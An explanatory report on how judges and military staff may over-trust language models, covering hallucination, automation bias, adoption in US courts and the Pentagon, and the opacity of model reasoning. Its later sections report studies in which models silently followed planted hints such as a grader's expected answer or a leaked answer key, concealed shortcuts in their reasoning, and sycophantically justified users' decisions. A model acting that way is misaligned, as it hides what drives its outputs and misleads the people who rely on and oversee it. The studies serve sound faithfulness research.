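# Relying on Language Models for Legal and Military Decisions: Overtrust, Opacity and Accountability

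## What does it mean to defer to a language model?

A language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is an AI system trained on text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Lawyers and judges use these models to find cases, summarise evidence and draft documents, and military staffs use them to condense intelligence and sketch courses of action. A person defers to a model when they accept its output as settling a question instead of judging it themselves. Deference is ordinary and often sensible, as when people accept a calculator's answer without redoing the arithmetic. It becomes a problem when people trust an output more than its reliability warrants. The problem is worse when users cannot find out what actually produced the output (opacity), or when no person or body can fairly or practically answer for the harm (an accountability gap).

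### How a language model produces text

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for judges in England and Wales, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), states that language models learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next best word or part of a word. A chatbot's answer is therefore the most likely combination of words, and "not necessarily the most accurate answer".

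*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network makes a mistake. Anything the model has learned about rules of evidence or tanks is stored in those connection strengths, not written in by developers. In post-training, developers reward outputs that human raters prefer or that pass a check, such as having the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Many recent models also generate intermediate steps before they answer, though those steps don't necessarily show what produced the answer.

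The product a lawyer uses is usually more than a language model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. These additions matter because a system with access to a case-law database can copy a citation from a real judgment, while a model on its own has to generate one.

Text composed by a language model can be fluent and wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible title and a year, but all the titles and years were wrong. Stronger models have since replaced these, but the paper offers a general explanation for such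 errors.

It starts from a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid and invalid. Take a test made up half of true statements and half of random plausible errors, and count a statement as "valid" if the model gives it more than a threshold probability. They prove that

$$\text{err} \ge 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is how often the model generates errors, and err_sort is how often it missorts the test statements. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after pre-training. When there are many more erroneous statements than valid ones, both corrections shrink, and the model must generate errors at roughly twice the rate at which it missorts. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn.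 If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the pre-trained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

A case citation seems to be a fact of the same sort, though this is an inference from the argument, not one of its examples. The details of a contract dispute don't determine the volume and page on which a law reporter printed the case. The form of a citation, however, follows a regular pattern. The model therefore learns best the grammar, register and layout by which readers recognise competent work, and these remain correct even when the content is wrong.

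A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training may not teach it to do so. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can also reward fabrication, meaning invented facts, quotations or sources that the output presents as real.

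### Informing, recommending, deciding

A decision support system gives a human decision-maker information, rankings or recommendations that the human may accept or reject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, apply the term to military targeting software, and it fits a language model in a judge's chambers equally well. The term covers quite different arrangements. A model *informs* when it summarises witness statements or intercepted radio traffic. It *recommends* when it proposes that the judge refuse bail, or that the commander strike one building before another. It *decides* in practice when the person who signs the order does not check the model's output, even if the official procedure leaves the decision to that person.

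*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is a morally important difference between software that informs a decision and software that recommends one. Software that processes intelligence takes over analytical work but does not necessarily displace human judgement on the gravest choices, whereas software that nominates targets lets people offload the choice of who might live or die. The distinction seems less clear for language models. A summary that omits the one witness who contradicts the others can shape a judgment as much as a draft order would, and a judge who reads only the summary cannot notice the omission. The English guidance is strict: "Judges must always read the underlying documents."

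A tool can go from recommending decisions to making them without any change in the written procedure. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), came across this in recruitment. Most employers it dealt with believed that their scoring tools only supported decisions, because a manager reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. In one case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager concentrates on the candidates a tool has scored green and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The tool therefore decides about the red candidates, even though the manager decides about the green ones. The ICO asks whether a person can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The answer can differ from one decision to the next.

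Under Britain's Data Protection Act 2018, as amended with full effect from February 2026, a law-enforcement decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar question in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Banks formally decided on the loans, but a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases", and the court treated the score itself as the decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

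A high rate of agreement is weak evidence of deference on its own, because a careful officer with an excellent system would also approve nearly everything. That officer differs from one who approves without checking in how they respond when the system is wrong.

The US Army's Patriot missile-defence system, which has no language model in it, provides examples of deference from Iraq in 2003. In two incidents it misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode, so a human operator confirmed the engagement. A researcher quoted in the paper describes the crews as "nominally in control". Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, training favoured rote drills over judgement, and Patriot had a good reputation from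 the 1991 Gulf War.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, distinguishes two forms. Students flew a simulated aircraft with a monitoring aid that was usually right and instruments they knew were always accurate. The aid failed to alert them to six events, and missing one of these was an error of *omission*. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and obeying it was an error of *commission*. On average, students obeyed about four of these six instructions. Seniority may offer little protection, since Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency about automation affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

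Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people reject automated advice that is more reliable than their own judgement. The usual military example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military one that was descending. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin say that the crew rejected the correct output. In an earlier brief, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita say only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. If the crew never took in the information, the case is a poorer example of algorithm aversion, because they could hardly have rejected it.

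Calibrated reliance means following a system more where it tends to be right and less where it tends to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) traces the idea to the principle in human-factors research that trust should match an aid's actual reliability. Someone who accepts four outputs in five at random is badly calibrated even if the system is right four times in five, because calibration requires knowing where the system is weak. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of current models as "jagged", because the models fail on some simple tasks but succeed on hard ones.

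"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve a system's output before it takes effect. The term applies however well or badly that person judges. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that the phrase creates a false sense of security, and gives an example in which human control makes things worse. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer is more dependable than they are.

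The examples below are invented. A targeting cell is the group of staff who identify and vet targets for attack.

| Term | In a judge's chambers | In a targeting cell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of commission | A model's draft applies a repealed time limit, and the judge adopts it with the new statute open on the desk | A model's summary calls a building a command post, and an officer nominates it despite a recent photograph of a school yard |
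| Error of omission | A summary of the file leaves out a medical report, and the judge never looks for one | The model lists no protected sites nearby, and nobody consults the register of hospitals |
| Algorithm aversion | The model correctly notes that a higher court has overruled the leading case, and the judge waves this away | The model correctly matches a vehicle's description to an ambulance, and the officer prefers a first impression |
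| Calibrated reliance | The judge uses the model for chronologies, where past checks found it dependable, and reads every authority in full | The officer accepts its translations of routine messages and sends local slang to a linguist |
| Human in the loop | An order has no force until the judge signs it | A strike cannot proceed until a commander approves it |

### Why study law and war together

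A court hears both sides, usually gives reasons and often allows an appeal, while nobody can reverse a military strike. But courts and armies share the conditions that make deference most dangerous and hardest to detect. Liberty, livelihood and life are at stake, and the right answer is often open to dispute even after the event. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews criminal risk scores partly because a missed court date or a new offence provides a clear benchmark. There is no such benchmark for the correctness of a legal opinion or the proper size of a damages award. The law of war has the same difficulty, since one of its tests is whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and no instrument measures that. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) adds that no system can remove all the uncertainty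 from a question such as what the enemy will do, and that combat data are scarce.

People who use language models for legal and military decisions learn late or never which outputs were wrong, and those who never learn can hardly judge how much to trust the model. If a judge jails a defendant, nobody will know whether that person would have offended on release. After an air strike, people may never find out who was in the building. In the experiments that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, lay people predicted reoffending relatively well in a study that gave them immediate feedback, and considerably worse in studies that did not.

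Decision-makers also have little time, especially in war. In its war against Iran, the United States reportedly used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, to give senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. A judge with a long list of bail hearings is under time pressure too, though less of it.

The people affected by a decision cannot examine how a model contributed to it. The English guidance says that judges need not generally describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, so a litigant may never learn that a model summarised the evidence. Armed forces classify much of how their systems work, and a person on a target list gets neither notice nor a hearing. Because outsiders can correct so few errors, catching them depends heavily on whoever checks the output before it takes effect.

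### Language models and earlier decision aids

Much of the research on how people treat automated advice concerns systems other than language models. The Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that American courts use before trial, applies fixed weights to nine factors about a defendant. Like other such scores, it predicts a narrow outcome from a few recorded facts, and someone can later check that outcome, at least for the people whom judges release. Image-recognition software labels what is in a picture. Lavender, the Israeli military's targeting database, belongs with the risk scores because, as Wood and colleagues describe it, it rates people on phone metadata, social-media connections and changes of address. Wood and colleagues argue more generally that a criticism of one type of system does not always apply to another.

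A language model takes almost any text and returns almost any text. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) identifies two differences between a language model's advice and earlier automated advice. The model's advice comes with a fluent explanation, which makes it more credible, and it covers many subjects. A risk score of five, by contrast, comes with no argument to support it. Because a language model covers so many subjects, users cannot learn a single error rate for it, so a lawyer who finds a model reliable on leases has learned little about its reliability on extradition.

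This limits what we can conclude from the older findings, whether they point towards over-reliance or away from it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign that judges over-rely on risk scores. Judges override them often, and in the first randomised field trial they followed the Public Safety Assessment 70% of the time, with no significant change in their errors. This is evidence that judges don't simply rubber-stamp the scores. But a risk score is a single number that judges weigh against their own impression of the defendant. A language model's draft ruling is already written as a judgment, and judges may read it before they have formed an impression, so it would be rash to assume that they would be as independent of it.

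Some language-model output is easier to check than a score. Anyone can look up a citation or check a quotation in a minute, but checking that a summary of four hundred pages has left nothing out takes about as long as reading the pages themselves. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some settings but reduced it where checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone.

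The findings about attention probably carry over best to language models. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency sets in when several tasks compete for the operator's attention, so it depends more on the operator's workload than on the kind of machine. The error rates measured in cockpits and bail hearings carry over much less well.

The categories are also merging in practice. Palantir's MetaConstellation, another of the company's data platforms, uses image recognition to track objects and separate software to parse text, and the company says users can ask it questions in plain English. In such a system, a mislabelled vehicle in a satellite photograph can reach the commander as part of a well-written answer. Research on image recognition is therefore relevant to the labelling error, and research on language models is relevant to whether anyone catches it.

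## How far do courts and armed forces already rely on language models?

In a December 2025 survey, most of the US federal judges who responded had tried an AI tool at work, but fewer than a quarter used one every week. The US military uses AI much more widely, and its chatbot portal had more than two million users in a single week in September 2026. Neither figure shows how often users accepted an answer without judging it. Governments have also announced many systems that do not exist yet.

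### Judges and their staff

The best figures on judges come from a survey in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), emailed to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges. Of the 112 who replied, about 62% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The two most popular tools were the AI research feature of the legal database Westlaw (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%).

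The replies show that 69 of the 502 judges sampled use AI. If none of the judges who did not reply use it, the true share is 14%, and if all of them do, the share is 91%. Neither extreme is plausible, but interest in AI may well affect who answers a survey about it. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, repeats the headline figure without its qualifications, writing that 60% of US judges are using AI tools, although the survey left out state judges and nearly a third of the users said that they used the tools "rarely".

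A further question asked what judges use AI for, and 110 answered. They could choose several tasks.

| Task | Judges | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 8 | 7.3% |
| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing orders, opinions and other filed documents | 3 | 2.7% |
| Drafting orders, opinions and other filed documents | 2 | 1.8% |
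| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

Few judges, then, said that they used AI to help with rulings. But the survey's "legal research" category can cover very different uses. One judge only asks AI broad, open-ended questions to find out which authorities to look at. Another might accept the tool's account of the law without checking it.

The survey probably also misses some use. Fifteen judges named an AI tool they used, three of them weekly, but then said they did not use AI in their work. Judges reported more legal research with AI by their clerks and other staff (39.8%) than by themselves, and several did not know what their staff did. One judge used no AI tools but received findings from a spouse who did. Judges can therefore rely on a model indirectly, sometimes without knowing it. About a third of judges allow their staff to use AI, a fifth formally forbid it and a quarter have no official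 policy.

The National Center for State Courts found that every judge in its study used generative AI, but it had selected early adopters, so the result does not show how common such use is. According to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, these judges benefited most from using AI for administrative work, such as speeches and training events. Some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work.

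### From transcription to AI arbitrators

Most of Britain's plan for AI in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, has not been carried out yet. In a press release of 9 June 2026, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, ministers promised AI legal assistants for routine casework, including research and case analysis. The technology was "yet to be developed", according to the New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays*. Officials will trial it in controlled settings before considering its use in the courts.

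Accounts differ on who will use these assistants. The government mentions legal professionals and staff, while the New Law Journal includes judges. This matters because when one party uses an assistant to analyse a case, the opponent has every reason to look for mistakes in the analysis, but nobody has that role when the judge uses one.

The tools already in use in British justice do more routine work. Every probation officer in England and Wales has Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes meetings with offenders, and immigration and asylum tribunals are trialling a similar tool for judges' case notes. Crown Court judges plan to use another tool to identify cases ready for trial and group similar hearings. Suttle reports that IBM is working with German regional courts on systems for tasks ranging from case management to drafting judgments. Ireland's Judicial Council, however, cautions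 judges against relying on AI for legal analysis.

Private dispute resolution has gone further. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute, and the American Arbitration Association now offers a service built around an AI arbitrator. Its chief technology officer, quoted by Suttle, says the whole concept is "to let the AI lead", while the human's role is to "review and validate the AI's output". The human therefore starts from a finished answer. Suttle gives no figures on how often reviewers change outcomes that should be changed, which would help show whether they defer to the AI. In a separate case, Quebec's courts annulled an arbitration award that appeared to be largely the work of AI.

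### The Pentagon's strategy and the 30-day rule

On 9 January, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" fighting force in a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He argued that military AI is a race, that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

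In the best-known part of the strategy, Hegseth told the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors in a way that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes this as a requirement to adopt frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, within 30 days. The strategy's wording is a little looser, since the department must be able to deploy a new model that quickly but need not adopt every one.

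In practice, adoption has been slower. When the Pentagon opened its chatbot portal, GenAI.mil, with Google's Gemini in December 2025, officials said that ChatGPT would soon follow. It arrived on 31 August 2026, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The delay suggests that security checks could still hold up a product that the leadership wanted. It does not prove that the rule has failed, because a first approval presumably takes longer than an update to a model that the department already hosts.

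Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, including the department's own testing rules. His list of "blockers" includes rules on data sharing, security sign-off for new software, contracting, and test and evaluation. Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Kane and Chaudhry criticise the haste but agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal.

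The strategy also uses funding to encourage the use of AI. An AI system's future funding will depend mainly on how much people use it and how it affects missions, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. This gives commanders a reason to get staff to use a tool, whether or not the staff know when to distrust it.

President Trump followed on 5 June with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its four pillars are faster adoption, adaptation of commercial and open-source models, assurance that systems are reliable and controllable, and accountability for lawful use. Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures so that they could bring in the most advanced models quickly. Kane and Chaudhry say he also required new models to be deployed within a month.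 The public text contains no such deadline, although Trump ordered a classified annex as well.

Their other complaint, that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no funding to it, is only partly fair. Trump gave the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, the same 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. But he did not say who must apply those methods to each new model or how that work would be funded.

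### Which models the US military uses

Most of the confirmed use is on GenAI.mil, a portal for sensitive but unclassified material that is open to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. More than two million people used it in one week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and about half a million people use it heavily (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that the military's version of ChatGPT supports document-heavy work on planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms. A bad answer on a travel form does little harm, so the number of users is a poor guide to how far the military relies on models for grave decisions.

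The military decisions this report covers mostly involve classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX to deploy their AI on networks for secret and more highly classified data. Kane and Chaudhry describe this as growth from one authorised vendor to eight. Anthropic's Claude was already running on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, but Anthropic is not among the eight because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use.

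The figure of eight counts vendors rather than language models in use. Some of the companies had yet to finalise their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when the models would be available, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Several of the eight mainly supply infrastructure. The starting figure of one is also too simple, because the military had already deployed OpenAI and SpaceX tools to some extent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*.

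It is harder to establish what people do with models on these networks. DefenseScoop's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. But Maven combines many tools, so some of those users may not be consulting a language model. CBS News reported that an internal Pentagon memo hinted at the use of Anthropic's AI in work on nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. That hint does not show what the model did, which could range from summarising maintenance records to advising on a launch.

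Other projects are at an earlier stage. During the Iran war, technical staff working alongside operators at US Transportation Command prototyped dozens of apps, some of them AI bots (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026), Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a network protection team made up entirely of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of tasks on a user's behalf.

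Outsiders may find it harder to follow the Pentagon's use of language models in future. The Pentagon recently renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and the office's website now lists only two officials. In November 2026, spokespersons would not confirm who directs the Maven programme (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

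### Target options within seconds

Agent Network, one of the seven projects in the January strategy, would bring AI agents close to decisions about whom to attack. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials say the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The contractors include Palantir and the newer company Lumbra, and the partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe.

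The announcement does not explain how the agents get from a scan to an option. Rosen and Anderson-Samways illustrate in *AI Decision Support Systems* how a system of this general kind might work. In their example, agents combine intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts by nearby civilians into a ranked list of targets. Each entry has a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. An analyst selects a target and asks for ways to strike it. When new intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and a higher risk to civilians. The commander and a military lawyer then weigh that risk against the chance that the target escapes. By this point the system has determined which targets they are comparing and how much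 harm they expect.

Officials say that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. Whether the system only makes recommendations in practice depends on how long commanders spend on each option, and the announcement sets no minimum. The January strategy gave the project a wide scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

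The Pentagon has announced the launch of Agent Network but said that testing and fielding were still to come. The strategy called for first demonstrations of the seven projects within six months. In August, Kane and Chaudhry wrote that the department had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. None of these accounts describes a commander using Agent Network in an operation.

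There are also doubts about whether agents are ready for such work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argues that some tasks require more computation than a language model can perform, because it does only a limited amount for each fragment of text. This objection is serious for a model that must answer at once, but weaker for an agent that works through many steps and hands calculations to other software. A defence intelligence official said that many Pentagon offices are starting to deploy agents and that keeping track of how each one performs is a major challenge.

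### Other armed forces

There is much less evidence about other countries, and it often concerns different technology. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention the growing use of decision support systems in Gaza and Ukraine, but they do not say which of these contain language models. Israel's army relied on software called Lavender to nominate targets, but Lavender is a scoring system, not a language model.

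American writing about China mostly concerns the threat it poses. In his memorandum, Trump accuses unnamed competitors of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no example. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyber, electronic and long-range attacks. A plan to attack American headquarters is not evidence that Chinese officers themselves rely on language models.

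### Why courts and armies want these tools

The main argument for using language models in the courts is that they could reduce delays. The Crown Court had a backlog of 80,200 cases at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly, and the magistrates' courts had another 379,400. The British government estimates that Justice Transcribe could free the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days of probation officers' time a year, but its announcement contains no such estimate for the legal assistants. Faster research would shorten the queue only if trials are delayed by preparation rather than by a shortage of judges, lawyers or courtrooms.

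Armed forces have more data than their staff can read. CSET argues that AI can help with almost any process in which people repeatedly interpret large amounts of varied data and then act on it. One of its examples is resupplying artillery units with ammunition. This seems a good place to start because staff soon learn whether the shells arrived, which helps them judge how far to trust the system, and because most supply mistakes are easier to correct than a strike on the wrong building.

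People who argue for using AI to speed up military decisions assume a capable enemy. The CSIS report says that AI can cut some decisions from days to minutes, and that a large traditional headquarters is too slow and too vulnerable in a war with China. If the enemy moves first, a careful answer may come too late. Trump's memorandum adds that AI can enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians. That depends on whether the model is right and whether anyone has time to notice when it is wrong.

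Kane and Chaudhry accept that militaries are competing, but argue that the advantage goes to the one that integrates a technology most broadly, not the first to field it. They expect operators to bypass a model if nobody has established where it fails, yet they also fear that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates will lead operators to defer too much. Both could happen, since an officer might trust a new model too much until its first bad mistake and too little afterwards.

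## Why can a reader not check a model's reasons by reading them?

A language model will give reasons for almost any answer, and they usually read well. But the model generates the reasons as text, just as it generates the answer, and they can omit whatever influenced the answer most. Users rarely see that influence because it is either impossible to read or kept secret.

### What the user cannot see

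The calculation is the hardest thing to inspect. A developer can record every number that passes through a model's network, but none has a label such as "this witness is unreliable".

A reader also cannot see the training data. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) advise commanders to ask whether the data support a system's conclusions. In one of their examples, an image-recognition model that learned to spot flooded buildings from pictures of Houston may do badly in Germany, where the landscape differs, and a user will not always notice. In law, a model that seems to reason its way to the right result in a reported case may have been trained on the judgment. This is one reason Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on an altered case.

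Users may not know everything that went into the prompt, because a legal research product can add the vendor's instructions and passages chosen by its search tool. The same question can also produce different answers by chance. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that a chat window hides this variation by showing only one answer. They criticise an opinion by Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge who consulted chatbots on whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. They found his approach brittle and poorly documented, although it looked cautious.

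Companies also keep details of their systems as trade secrets. ByteDance has not disclosed even the size of its Seed-1.6-Flash model. Probasco and colleagues reviewed decision support systems offered to armed forces and wrote that they lacked exact information about how each system works internally.

Military classification further limits who can inspect the data a model learned from. Scale AI advertises that customers can fine-tune, or train further, its defence chatbot Donovan on classified data. Neither a court nor an officer without clearance for that data can look up what the chatbot learned from it.

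Vendors can also change a model without telling its users. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found that when a hint changed the answer of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint 75% of the time. An earlier team had found 39%. One of the three explanations Young offers for the difference is that the model available under that name had changed between the two studies. The Pentagon wants to be able to field new models within 30 days of release, so officers could lose a familiar model just as they learn where it fails.

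A court order or a contract could force a vendor to disclose the model's instructions or to keep one version running, but neither would make the model's calculation readable.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a model's intermediate steps, or chain of thought, faithful when the prompt affects the answer through them. The steps must contain everything in the prompt that influenced the answer, and changing them must change the answer. If the model would have given the same answer regardless of the steps, they are a rationalisation. Researchers have tested faithfulness by removing the reasoning, inserting mistakes or substituting meaningless filler. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), the results varied between models and tasks.

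Young tested whether models' written reasoning acknowledges hints that change their answers. Twelve reasoning models from nine developers answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions, first without help and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young assumed the hint was the cause. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also varied widely with the kind of hint.

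| What the hint said | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission gives this answer | 3,232 | 79.4% |

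The reasoning most often left out an expert's opinion and an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. Case files and staff papers often contain expert opinions, and a long chat includes many of the model's earlier answers.

These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. A looser method, which accepted any reasoning containing certain keywords, gave a rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor's opinion. The gap suggests that the reasoning often mentioned the professor without giving the opinion as the reason for the answer. In such a case, a reader would see the real influence mentioned but apparently disregarded. Even the 69.7% may be too favourable, because Young's hints were blunter than those of Chen and colleagues, who had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

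People who read only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Models that don't write long reasoning give readers little to examine. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that seven such models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rarely mentioned the cues that had influenced their answers.

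Young had planted the hints and run every question with and without them, and so could spot the omissions. A judge who reads a model's memo once does not know which influence to look for.

Even complete reasoning may not show which steps did the work. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this with small Qwen3 models, mostly on mathematics problems. They cut the reasoning off after each step, let the model finish 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. They define the importance of a step as

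$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

V(s) is the chance that the model reaches that answer, given the prompt and the reasoning so far, s. Q(s,a) is that chance after the model adds step a. In one geometry solution, two steps mentioned a possible error in much the same words, but one left the chance unchanged and the other increased it from about 52% to about 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of what was achievable. The experiment did not include human readers, who might do better. When the researchers switched on the longer reasoning mode of Qwen3-1.7B, the share of responses in which the model was likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%. This suggests that in those responses, the model may have written much of its reasoning after it had already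 settled on an answer.

Training can make omissions more common. In one small training run that Google analysed, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end, according to the Gemini 4 Argon safety card (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

A better check than reading the reasons is to change the factor presented as decisive and see whether the answer changes, a test that *Position* (2026) describes. If the model's stated reason for refusing bail is a missed court date, the user can delete the missed date and ask again. Few people run this experiment on a document that already looks well argued.

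### Reasons that suit the person asking

Models also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Young cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which five earlier assistants all consistently shifted towards answers the user had suggested.

A model asked to argue for a decision is almost certain to support it. Nielsen and colleagues recount a study by Liu and Li, who found that judges in a Shenzhen court decided on an outcome first and then asked a model to justify it. The model's arguments always supported the judge's initial decision, and Liu and Li warn that a judge who reviews such text can easily overlook errors that fit the decision. An officer who asks a model to argue for a strike is likely to get an argument for it, whatever the merits of the target.

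The research in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations make people more discerning when the output is easy to check, and merely more trusting when it is hard to check. A rationale based on one quoted clause of a lease may well improve a lawyer's judgement. If the rationale is that six intelligence reports together point to a command post, checking it means reading all six and looking for relevant reports that were left out. Under time pressure, such an explanation probably just increases trust.

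Just seeing an answer may also bias a reader towards it. Nielsen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which an arbitrary number influenced sentencing at least as much as precedent did. They suggest that a chatbot's figure could affect judges in the same way, but have not tested this. They also suspect that judges will turn to models mostly in hard cases, where people are least sure and models may be more likely to fail.

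### What courts and commanders need reasons for

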